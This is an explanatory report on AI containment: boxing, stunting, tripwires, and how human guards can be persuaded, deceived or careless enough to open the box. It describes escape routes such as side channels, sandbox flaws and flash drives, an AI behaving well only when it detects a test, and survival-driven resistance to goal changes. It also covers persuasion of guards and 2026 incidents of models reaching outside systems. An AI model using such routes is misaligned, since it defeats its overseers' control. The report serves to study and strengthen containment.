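# Boxing, Stunting and Tripwires: How Human Guards Can Undermine the Containment of an AI

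## What capability control is and where people come into it

Capability control means limiting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, whatever its goals. A developer might run the system on a computer with no network connection, give it little memory, or set it to shut down at the first sign of trouble. The standard classification of these methods comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book is about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field, but developers now use some of the same methods when testing existing systems.

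All of the methods need people to put questions to the system, read its answers, set how tight the limits should be and decide what to do when an alarm goes off. Guards, meaning anyone who talks to a contained system, reads its output or can loosen its limits, are part of the protection but can also undo it.

### The problem of testing an unknown system

Developers test a program to find out what it does, and with most programs the test itself is harmless. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argue in *The AGI Containment Problem* that this may not hold for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Its developers would have to run it to learn how capable it was and what goals it had. If it could attack the computer it ran on, they would be exposed to that danger while testing for it.

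Their example is a system that plays the video game *Super Mario Brothers* and whose only aim is a high score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number its memory can hold, about 2.1 billion. A capable system would look for such bugs too, since for the system they are as much a part of the game as running and jumping. If the software that reports the score can represent larger numbers, the system could raise its score further by breaking out of the simulated console and running code on the machine underneath, even though nobody had given it the aim of escaping. From that machine it might discover the internet, and other copies of the game with low scores.

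Switching off the computer is an obvious way to stop an AI, but it depends on somebody noticing the danger in time and being willing to act. The science writer Brian Clegg suggested it in a review of Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on control, quotes the suggestion that operators could pull the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Babcock and colleagues grant that this works for ordinary software, but they expect that a system that understood its situation could find ways around it.

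### Bostrom's classification

Bostrom treats the difficulty as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and knows things the principal does not. An AI project contains two such problems, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in a 2014 summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The sponsors must get the engineers to do what the sponsors want, which is a familiar difficulty in any company. The engineers must then get the AI system to do what they want, which Bostrom calls the control problem.

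Bostrom divides methods of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. He thinks developers must have at least one in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards they may be unable to constrain it at all.

One advantage of capability control, regardless of how well it works, is that people can more easily agree on what counts as safe. People disagree about which values a free-acting AI system should have, so a system that one group considers safe may alarm another. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) points out that these groups would largely agree that a confined question-answering system is safe if it stays in its box and answers accurately. The main drawback is that containment does little more than gain time. *Superintelligence 13* compares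 it to slowing down AI research, since a contained system does not stop a less careful developer from releasing an uncontained one. The guide adds that a contained system might still do useful work in the meantime.

Bostrom lists four kinds of capability control. The first is boxing, which means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few restricted channels. Developers can restrict the system physically, by giving it no robotic arms and keeping an air gap, which means that its computer has no network connection to the outside. They can also restrict the flow of information, for example by limiting the system's contact with people to receiving typed questions and returning typed answers. Boxing suits an oracle, an AI system that acts only by answering questions.

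Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals, without limiting its abilities. In the most detailed version, the system's final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, or reward tokens, which its developers hand over one at a time and will destroy if it misbehaves. The first token provides 99% of all the value the system can ever obtain, the second provides 99% of the remainder, and so on, so the next token always holds nearly all the value it can still gain. Bostrom concludes that the system would always obey if it believed that disobeying carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and obeying carried a risk below 1%. He doubts that the scheme is safe, partly because people would administer the tokens, and a system that distrusted those people, or feared that something might happen to them, could take precautions of its own.

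Stunting means deliberately limiting an AI system's speed, memory, knowledge or skills. For example, developers could run the system on slow hardware. They could also restrict its data to facts about peptide chemistry, hoping to make it useful to chemists without giving it any knowledge of computer networks or the people who run them.

A tripwire is a mechanism that detects signs of danger and automatically shuts the system down. These signs may include an attempt to breach the containment, an unexpected ability, or a suspicious change in how the system works internally. For example, the system could take a weekly test of hacking skill and be shut down if it scores above a set limit.

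### Why a contained system might try to get out

Capability control matters mainly because a system might have a reason to leave its box without being malicious. The usual argument for this rests on two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

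Survival is the clearest case. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's illustration that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The machine therefore has a reason to survive even if it values only the coffee and not its own existence. Similarly, the sand-counting system has a reason to prevent its developers from changing its goal, because it would then stop counting. More computing power and information would also help it. A box would hinder all of these aims. Babcock and colleagues derive a similar list for systems under test, which would probably want to pass the test (even if they lack the property being tested), take control of the test environment, and copy themselves to computers outside it.

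Researchers dispute how much this argument predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that its defenders tend to run together. The first is that certain things, including power, would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would actually pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons.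 This is some evidence that current models understand the limits people take for granted, though a model's answer about an imagined case is a weak guide to how it would act on its own.

Tarsney is more sympathetic, but also finds limits. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals as a random draw in which every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent values. He also assumes that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected value, which he acknowledges is a substantive assumption. Under these conditions, power is a convergent goal to some degree. However, Tarsney also proves that no measure of power of this kind can rank every set of options an agent might face, so in many situations the argument yields no prediction. It is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The case for expecting escape attempts is therefore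 stronger for a superintelligence than for a system that would gain little by escaping.

The case for containment can survive most of this criticism because it only requires that some systems, with aims nobody has yet checked, would use an exit if they found one. That is a much weaker claim than the strongest of Thorstad's three. A system that also cared about staying within its instructions might well leave the exit alone, but developers run tests partly to find out whether they have built such a system. In 2026, several AI models did reach real systems outside their test environments.

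### What guards do

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to get out of its box eventually, and his reason concerns people more than hardware. "Human beings are not secure systems", he writes, in a line that Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes in its review of the book. To see where the insecurity might lie, it helps to list the work that people do around a contained system:

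- They ask it questions. Every question also carries information into the box, and Armstrong warns that developers cannot know how much a superintelligence would infer from it.
- They read its answers, and usually its log files and test results too. Babcock and colleagues think that above some level of intelligence even the logs call for great care.
- They maintain the machine, which means installing software, replacing parts and moving data in and out.
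- They set its limits. Software can enforce a rule about who may communicate with the system and how, but developers have to choose the rule, and they can change it.
- They respond to alarms. A tripwire may halt the system by itself, but somebody then has to work out why and decide whether to start the system again.

One person may do all five jobs in a small project, but a large company divides them among different teams, and some of the people who matter most may never interact with the system. For example, an executive who can approve internet access for a model is as much a guard as the researcher who types the questions.

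### Four ways a guard can fail

The system may persuade or deceive a guard. A guard may also make a mistake, or loosen a limit because it has become too burdensome to keep. Each of these failures may give the system access it should not have, so they can look alike from outside, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

A persuaded guard understands the system's request and has come to agree with it. Armstrong argues that good character offers little protection against persuasion. An advanced oracle could offer riches to a greedy guard or a world without poverty, war or disease to an unselfish one, and it could look for the argument most likely to work on each guard. Even a human can sometimes persuade a guard. In one series of role-play games, a person playing the AI talked the guard into releasing it in three of five attempts.

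A deceived guard does not realise what they are letting through. The system might supply the design for a valuable new technology that hides a harmful function, or an image that contains a concealed message. It might also behave well in a test because it has worked out that it is being tested, and the guard who reads the results will then relax the limits in good faith. Security specialists use the term social engineering for getting past a security measure by persuading or deceiving the people who operate it.

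People can weaken containment by mistake, without the system doing anything to cause it. According to Babcock and colleagues, air gaps are harder to maintain than they sound, partly because developers working around a technical problem may create an unintended connection. A system that had never tried to escape would then have a way out, while its guards still believed it was isolated.

Finally, a guard may understand a limit and still decide that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Babcock and colleagues call containment light if it burdens developers about as much as using a software library, medium if it involves noticeable compromises, and heavy if it severely hinders the work. Restricting a system to a handful of multiple-choice answers would make it very hard for the system to talk its way out, but this is a heavy measure because it also makes the system much less useful and harder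 to study. Babcock and colleagues thought that developers doing AI research in 2016 were unlikely to adopt anything beyond light containment. Danaher's summary for IEET records similar worries in Bostrom's chapter, where sponsors may refuse to accept a boxed system's loss of function and developers may lose patience with tripwires that keep interrupting them. This complicates the familiar principal-agent problem between sponsors and engineers, because the sponsors may be the ones who want the limits loosened. Armstrong describes an extreme case in which the economy comes to depend so heavily on an oracle that nobody dares to turn it off.

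The danger from persuasion and deception should grow as the system becomes more capable. Mistakes and cost pressures can undo containment even when the system isn't trying to escape, and training guards to resist manipulation would not address either problem. The failures can also combine. A system that was trying to escape might wait for a mistake, or make itself so useful that people began to see its limits as expensive.

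This report covers five kinds of evidence on how often guards fail, in the following order. The first is theoretical arguments about each containment method, from physical isolation and restricted answers to stunting and tripwires. These arguments identify what could go wrong but give little idea of how often it would. The second is role-play games, whose participants call the guard a gatekeeper. The third is randomised trials of persuasion, in which researchers assign people by chance to different conversations or messages and compare their opinions afterwards. These trials report the shift in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, in percentage points (pp). The fourth is case reports about guards and checkers in real organisations, including some whom nobody was trying to influence, and the fifth is the containment incidents of 2026.

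## Boxing by physical isolation, and the people who can open the box

A box usually has several barriers, so an AI system that gets past one still faces the others. Some barriers are physical, such as the absence of a network cable, and others are programs that limit which files and devices the system can reach. Engineers understand most of them fairly well because they already use them against spies and malicious software. Every box also has people with the authority to open it, and much of the dispute about boxing is about how much protection the barriers provide given that these people can open the box.

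### What each layer stops

The most basic measure is to keep the system from moving anything. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes giving an oracle no manipulators and little or no control over equipment with moving parts, so that it could not begin to manufacture things. The machine could sit in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, inside a concrete bunker with explosives that a guard could set off. These measures prevent the system from acting on the world directly, but it could still try to get a person to act for it.

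An air gap blocks the quickest escape route, since a system without a network connection cannot copy itself to a distant computer. But developers still need to bring in software and take out results. Turchin (2021) notes in *Catching Treacherous Turn* that data could leave in a virus on a flash drive, much as the Stuxnet worm got into Iranian infrastructure. Babcock and colleagues add that an air gap places a significant burden on developers.

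A computer without a network connection may still be able to send signals. Its circuits emit radio waves as they work, and a program can vary those waves by changing details of its computation. Shielding can block them, but it is used mainly by militaries. Sound and heat can also carry information. *Multi-box* proposals, which would keep several superintelligences in separate boxes, depend heavily on preventing such leaks. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) does not cover the engineering this would require. A leak needs a receiver, so it matters most if another device or an accomplice is within range.

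A virtual machine is software that imitates a whole computer inside a real one. The AI system runs on the imitation (the guest) and should be able to reach the real machine (the host) only through channels the developers allow. This setup can limit network traffic, separate programs that share hardware, and keep the system away from firmware, the low-level software stored in a computer's components. Babcock and colleagues found that researchers were still discovering flaws that let a program escape from the guest into the host. They also worried about graphics processors, the chips that do much of the computation in modern AI, because these share memory with the host but lack the protections of ordinary processors.

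An operating-system sandbox is a lighter barrier. Developers specify which files and other resources a program may use, and the operating system blocks access to everything else. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, models that act by using software tools. Each tool should have a restricted view of the files, limited network access, and no passwords or other credentials unless somebody explicitly grants them. The protection is incomplete if a tool can open an unrestricted command line, call a helper program outside the sandbox, or communicate through an unfiltered channel.

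For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandbox and virtual machine they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix the flaws that are easy for humans to find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to withstand a system smarter than a human. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) point to Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that had existed for nearly a decade and allowed a program to gain privileges it should not have had.

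In a secure reset, developers restore the hardware to a clean state after a test so that nothing the system stored can influence the next one. This is harder than erasing a disk, because an unsafe system might hide a dormant copy of itself in firmware. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend never giving the system device access that would let it rewrite firmware. A reset can stop a system from preparing an escape over many tests, but it cannot retrieve information that has already left the box, including what the guards remember of their conversations with the system.

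### Dumb barriers and complete containers

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom prefer "dumb" barriers to sophisticated ones. A superintelligent oracle could conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock by blinking a light at it, but it "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". A wall processes no signals, so it can't contain the kind of processing mistake that an oracle might exploit in a lock. By the same reasoning, removing a network cable is better than filtering its traffic with software.

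A dumb barrier such as a wall blocks both a cure for a disease and a computer virus, so somebody has to decide what to carry past it. Simpler barriers leave more of these decisions to human guards.

Isolation is also only part of what developers need if they want to learn anything from a test. Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container:

- It should prevent unintended input and output. This covers internet access, but also radio interference and deleted files that remain on a disk.
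- It should protect log files and debugging information, so that developers see what the system actually computed and not what it wants to show them.
- It should support reliable checks that shut the system down if something goes wrong. The system should be unable to remove these checks or inspect them in detail.
- Developers should be able to repeat a test on the same inputs and get the same result, which helps them study suspicious behaviour.
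- They should be able to reset the hardware securely.
- Several tests that run at once, or on the same hardware, should have no way of communicating with one another.

An air gap does little to meet most of these requirements. A system with no outside connection could still falsify its own test results, and its developers might then release it. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, although Babcock and colleagues believed that developers could build a suitable container mostly from existing tools.

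They also expected the right grade of containment, from light to heavy, to depend on the research. Light containment seemed enough for the systems of 2016, but they doubted it would be enough for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself. They considered heavy containment worth studying despite its cost, because theory can sometimes guarantee that it works against a particular weakness. An accessible off-switch, for example, has negligible cost, whereas an air gap would probably count as at least medium.

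A medium container that researchers leave intact could offer more protection than a heavy one that they keep bypassing. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues worry about a container that researchers can use only up to a point, after which someone breaks a critical part of it to get around a limitation.

### The argument that people are the weak point

The best-known early argument against confinement concerns the advice a machine could give the people confining it. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could keep superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and safely examine their results. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that, over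 years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

At that ratio, a master who spends one minute reading a message gives the prisoner almost two years to prepare the next one. The prisoner does not need to be smarter than the masters. Vinge calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and he expects more advanced forms of superintelligence to differ from people much more deeply.

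The thought experiment is persuasive about planning, but less so about knowledge of the guards. The prisoner can learn how the masters respond only as quickly as they respond, so most of those two years would pass without new evidence about what might persuade them. Extra thinking time may compensate for this, particularly if the prisoner already knows a great deal about people, but speed alone does not guarantee that it will.

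The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion. He imagined developers creating AI systems inside a simulated world, from which nothing could leak out, and observing them until it was clear whether they were safe. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because even watching a system lets information out, and a system must affect the people outside to be of any use. Those people will presumably also have some way to give it more access, since many of its potential benefits depend on that.

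Chalmers thought that cutting off conversation would not be enough. A superintelligence that had read human texts could model human psychology and behave in ways that made its observers want to release it. Developers would therefore also have to keep out information about people, and even the design of the simulated world might contain clues. Today's language models don't meet this condition, since they learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Chalmers still thought simulated worlds would be useful in the early stages of AI, when systems were less capable, but he believed a superintelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to.

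Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom make a broader case against relying on guards, describing the people around an oracle as error-prone, power-hungry and open to manipulation. Even if the oracle does nothing, a power-hungry guard might open the box to gain its abilities for themselves, or for a government or company that has paid them. Turchin similarly warns that an employee might steal the system's code for selfish purposes, or that spies might steal it. Making the AI perfectly obedient would not reduce the risk of this kind of theft.

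### When one guard can open every layer

Security engineers usually deal with imperfect barriers by using several at once, which they call defence in depth. Its value depends on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose that an air gap, a virtual machine and a sandbox each have a 10% chance of failing over the course of a project. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

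Suppose one guard has the authority to open all three barriers, and the system has a 10% chance of winning that guard over. The system gets out if the guard gives in or if all three barriers fail. If these events are independent too, the chance of escape is 1 − (0.9 × 0.999), or about 10.1%, which is roughly a hundred times higher than it was without the guard.

Some variations on the same example show which changes would help:

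| Arrangement, with a 10% failure rate for each barrier and guard | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| Three barriers that nobody can open | 0.1% |
| Three barriers, and one guard who can open them all | 10.1% |
| Five barriers, and one guard who can open them all | 10.0% |
| Three barriers, and ten guards who can each open them all | 65.2% |
| Three barriers, and two guards who must both agree | 1.1% |
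| The same, but whatever wins over one guard has a 50% chance of winning over the other | 5.1% |

Two extra barriers make almost no difference, because the chance of escape can never be lower than the chance that the guard opens the box. Requiring a second guard to agree helps much more, but nearly half of that benefit disappears in the last row, where the same argument tends to work on both guards, as it might if they have similar training and values. The 10% figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a rate for a real containment project.

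Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the general point with ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10%, and the other nine techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai discuss methods of training safe AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to containment.

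Even technical barriers may not fail independently. Turchin calculates that four layers, each with a 10% failure rate, would all fail together only once in 10,000 cases, but warns that this multiplication may not work against a capable agent. An agent good enough at finding weaknesses to pass one layer may well be good enough to pass the others, or may find a route that avoids them. Engineers can often treat accidents in separate components as unrelated, but that assumption is unsafe when one adversary is looking for flaws in all of them.

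Babcock and colleagues identify this problem in their own design for a layered container. An AI system would normally have to break through the layers one at a time, but they also mark two ways for it to gain a much higher level of control through its outputs. They consider these routes more critical to defend because each leaves fewer effective layers of protection. A guard who reads an answer and then changes the system's permissions is an example of this kind of route.

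If each box has some chance of failing, keeping several systems in separate boxes raises the chance that at least one box will fail. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* lists this among the limitations of its own proposal.

### The proof that containment is undecidable

One response would be to replace the guards' judgment with a program that permits harmless actions and blocks harmful ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no program could do this for every possible AI system. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can determine this correctly for every program and input.

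The proof works by contradiction:

1. Assume that a checking program called Harm exists. Given any program and its input, Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out an action that harms people.
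3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and only then. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer also reveals whether T stops on input I. Since this works for every T and every I, Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could perform at least one harmful action. A program that contained it perfectly would first have to solve the harming problem. In practice, the check might never finish. Co-author Iyad Rahwan explains in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that an observer would not know whether the algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI.

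The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a method that gives the right answer for *every* program, but leaves open whether a particular program can be analysed. For example, a programmer can prove that a program that adds two numbers and then stops does stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, stress this limit when discussing a similar result about whether an AI system does what its makers intend: "The keyword here is arbitrary." Developers can build a program from parts whose behaviour they have already proved, instead of accepting an arbitrary program and then testing it.

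Melo and colleagues describe a simple construction in which a judge program checks each output of any model that is certain to stop, if necessary because it has a time limit. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default instead. Every output the system returns therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the model's objective. The hard part is writing a judge that captures what people consider acceptable. Melo and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can fail once developers run the model in a loop as an agent, since the loop may never end.

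Real computers also have finite memory, so questions about them are decidable in principle. But even a machine with one megabit of memory has about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, far too many to check.

The theorem's definition of containment also doesn't fit the kind of box that Armstrong describes. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. A concrete wall fails this definition because it also stops harmless actions, but it may still keep the machine in. The theorem therefore rules out a program that can distinguish perfectly between harmful and harmless behaviour, but it does not rule out a barrier that blocks both.

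Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that mathematicians can verify restricted classes of programs, but they expect people to give a superintelligence powerful sensors and access to the state of the world so that it can help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This prediction about what people will demand from the machine may well be true, but computability theory cannot establish it. They also concede that people run billions of ordinary programs every day without proof of safety, although they question whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

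A journal published a version of the paper in 2021. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge then issued a short reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

### Proving the container instead of the AI

Moon and Varshney avoid having to predict the AI by proving that its container carries out only actions that comply with a fixed policy. The container is the agentic framework, the software through which an AI model takes actions such as opening files or sending data. They assume the model is completely unpredictable and could request any action in the framework's vocabulary at any moment, so their proof holds for every sequence of requests.

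The proof compares an abstract model of the framework, which obeys the policy by design, with a description of how the software actually operates. Moon and Varshney show that both start in matching states and that every step of the real software corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract model, so the software can never take a forbidden step. They proved this for PocketFlow, a very small framework, and checked the proof with a program called Dafny. The result would still hold for a more intelligent AI model, because the proof covers every request that any AI model could make.

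The guarantee depends on every external effect passing through the framework. A flaw in the operating system or hardware could provide another way out, so Moon and Varshney recommend placing an ordinary sandbox underneath. The proof also covers only the type of action and its formal details, not whether a message is honest.

People therefore still influence even a verified container in two ways. They write the policy, which may be bad even if the proof is correct, and they can change it later. A policy that lets the model send text to a guard also lets it send text that persuades the guard to loosen the policy. Verification could greatly reduce the risk from software flaws at this boundary and still leave the 10% in the earlier example almost unchanged.

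### Why defenders still want a box

Defenders of boxing generally accept that guards are vulnerable. Armstrong replies that a well-designed physical box would remove every means of escape except social engineering. With access to a factory, a superintelligence would have countless ways of getting out, and he considers it "a definite achievement" to take these away. This seems right, since it leaves developers with one problem to study instead of many, although that problem may be the hardest.

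Armstrong also argues that developers would find it easier to make a safe oracle than a safe AI that acts freely, since they would not first have to settle whose values it should have. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* estimates the difference using Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that can produce a given description. Human values would take a much longer description than "stay in the box and answer accurately", so by this measure a safe AI that acts freely is many orders of magnitude harder to specify. Armstrong cautions against taking the calculation too literally, and it doesn't measure how difficult it would be to make a system follow even the shorter description.

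Babcock and colleagues agree with Vinge that containment is not a long-term solution. They propose it as a way for developers to test systems while working on more durable forms of safety, such as teaching an AI what people value or designing it to accept correction. A system with both properties would not need a box, but experience with other software suggests that developers are very unlikely to build one correctly on the first attempt. They would combine several dissimilar barriers with software that detects intrusions, so that a flaw in one barrier would not compromise the whole container and developers might have time to respond.

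Turchin develops the idea of layers by comparing an AI system with a nuclear power plant. A reactor's basic design limits the chain reaction, and emergency systems shut the reactor down if the reaction starts to grow. A concrete building contains radioactivity if the shutdown fails, and distance from cities reduces the harm if the building also fails. The equivalents for AI are a safe design, limits on self-improvement with automatic shutdown, isolation from the outside world, and measures to stop a system that has already escaped.

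Boxing is the third of these levels, and Turchin gives it only about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. He thinks that if developers ever needed the box to hold, they would most likely have failed already. He is more optimistic about combining all four levels, for which he collects more than 50 measures. He thinks that together they could have a relatively high probability of containing an AI of about human ability, but might not contain a superintelligence. He therefore argues that developers should use the time while containment holds to prevent a superintelligence from emerging inside the box.

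He also recommends using the most capable systems sparingly. If each question put to an oracle carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, asking 1,000 questions gives about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This assumes that the risk is the same for every question, which might not hold if the oracle learned about its guards from earlier questions.

The nuclear comparison is useful partly because it includes human failures. Turchin notes that the Chernobyl plant lacked a concrete containment building, that its emergency generators were off, and that the disaster happened while the staff were simulating an accident. AI guards might face a harder task than the staff of a power plant because an AI, unlike a reactor, could try to persuade them to switch off its safety systems.

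Turchin's advice for guards follows the practice of other dangerous industries. No single person should have the authority to release the AI, and a group should discuss any communication with it. Delays between messages would give operators more time to think, while supervisors and simple monitoring programs would watch the operators. Developers should keep personal information about operators secret, since the AI could use it to manipulate them. Turchin points to airline pilots, who typically make several mistakes an hour. They have an accident only about once in a million flights because a second pilot and other safeguards catch the errors.

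The comparison with pilots is most convincing for ordinary mistakes, which two people are unlikely to make at the same time. It is weaker for persuasion, because a system that can talk to both guards can try the same argument on each. Separating the guards, or choosing people who disagree about a lot, might make their failures more independent. It would also slow every decision, which would give developers who wanted quick answers a reason to go back to one guard.

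## Limiting what the AI can say to its guards

To keep persuasive arguments from reaching the guard, several proposals limit how long the AI system can talk, what form its answers can take, or what it can remember from one question to the next. Other designs allow longer answers but try to remove the system's incentive to influence the people who read them.

### Shorter conversations and shorter answers

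The mildest restriction is a ban on long, undirected talk. Guards prepare their questions in advance, read the answers and end the session, so the system has less opportunity to get to know them or to try one argument after another. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, but only about as persuasive when it was limited to human writing speed and message length. The ban does not limit what the system can put into a single answer, and guards have to enforce it on themselves, even when they find a conversation useful and have a reason to continue it.

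*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests limiting the AI's output, in the strictest case to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Information theory measures this limit in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N options carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(N) bits, so a three-way answer carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.58 bits.

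An ordinary chat reply carries far more information than a three-way answer. Hackenburg and colleagues collected AI replies that averaged 294 words, or about 1,760 characters at six characters per word, counting spaces. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model predicted 925 short stories, and their result was consistent with Shannon's estimate. At one bit per character, an average reply carries as much information as about 1,100 three-way answers.

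| Form of answer | Information, at most or roughly | Equivalent in three-way answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 0.6 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.58 bits | 1 |
| One choice from a list of 32 | 5 bits | 3 |
| The first three significant figures of a probability | 10 bits | 6 |
| A debater's average reply (54 words) | 320 bits | 200 |
| An AI's average chat reply (294 words) | 1,760 bits | 1,100 |

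The figures for English are rough. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text keeps getting easier to predict as the preceding passage grows, up to at least 10,000 characters, so one bit per character may be too high for the later parts of a long document. But a system that used letters as a code instead of writing English could send up to 4.8 bits per character, though a guard would notice the gibberish. In either case, a chat reply would still carry far more information than the answer to a three-way question. A guard who asked one such question a minute would need more than 18 hours to receive as much information as a single chat reply contains.

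Throttling slows the flow of information but does not limit the total. Twenty answers with three options each can form about 3.5 billion different sequences, enough to pick out one message from a very long list. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* claims only that a social engineering attack would take considerably longer. Guards can also defeat the limit themselves. To get a full design from a yes-or-no oracle, a guard could ask whether the first bit of the design is a 1, then use a short script to ask about the rest. Developers would therefore need to cap the total number of answers as well as the length of each one.

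### Why few bits can still have a large influence

The number of bits in an answer measures how many alternatives it selects from, which has little to do with the consequences of the choice. If a regulator asks whether to approve a drug, "yes" carries at most one bit but may affect millions of people. The system does not have to smuggle anything past the guard, because the guard has asked for advice and intends to use it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges that throttling cannot prevent this kind of influence, and that an oracle could use the content of its answers to steer human development.

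The answers may even be accurate. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces a 90% chance, investors put in money, everyone works hard, and the chance really is 90%. If it announces 10%, investors stay away and the chance is 10%. Both answers are correct once people have read them, so accuracy does not determine which one the oracle should give. Its choice between them takes a single bit but largely decides what happens to the company.

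This weakens one of the most natural checks on an oracle, which is to compare its forecasts with what later happens. A guard who did so would find the forecasts well calibrated and might trust the oracle more.

### Yampolskiy's safe questions

One way to reduce this influence is to ask the AI only questions that people could answer without its help. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011), a response to Chalmers's discussion of leakproof simulated worlds, proposes a confinement protocol that allows only these "safe questions". Ideally, each possible answer would be equally likely beforehand and would fit into a single bit. A group of experts could review every question before anyone asked it. Only unintelligent programs would supervise the system and pass messages to and from it, and none would have a command for releasing it.

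Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each taking three years to develop and test. Suppose exactly one works and the scientist has no idea which. Picking at random produces a cure after three years or six, for an average of four and a half. A truthful oracle would reduce this to three, saving a year and a half on average. If the oracle lied, the cure would take six years, but it could have taken that long anyway if the scientist had picked at random.

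The protocol is less cautious about a series of questions than about a single one. Suppose people ask an oracle to make 20 choices between two options, and in each choice one option has a serious drawback that no human has noticed. Coin tosses would select the worse option all 20 times only about once in a million attempts, but a hostile oracle that had noticed the drawbacks could do it every time. A better test of safety would therefore be whether people could accept the worst possible combination of answers.

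Safe questions at least let guards check the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends asking only questions that people could solve given enough time, then testing perhaps a thousand of the answers in full. The guards should choose which ones to test at random, after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot behave well only on the tests. If 1% of its answers were false, a thousand checks would miss every falsehood only about once in 23,000 attempts. But if the oracle told one decisive lie among a million answers, the same number of checks would have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

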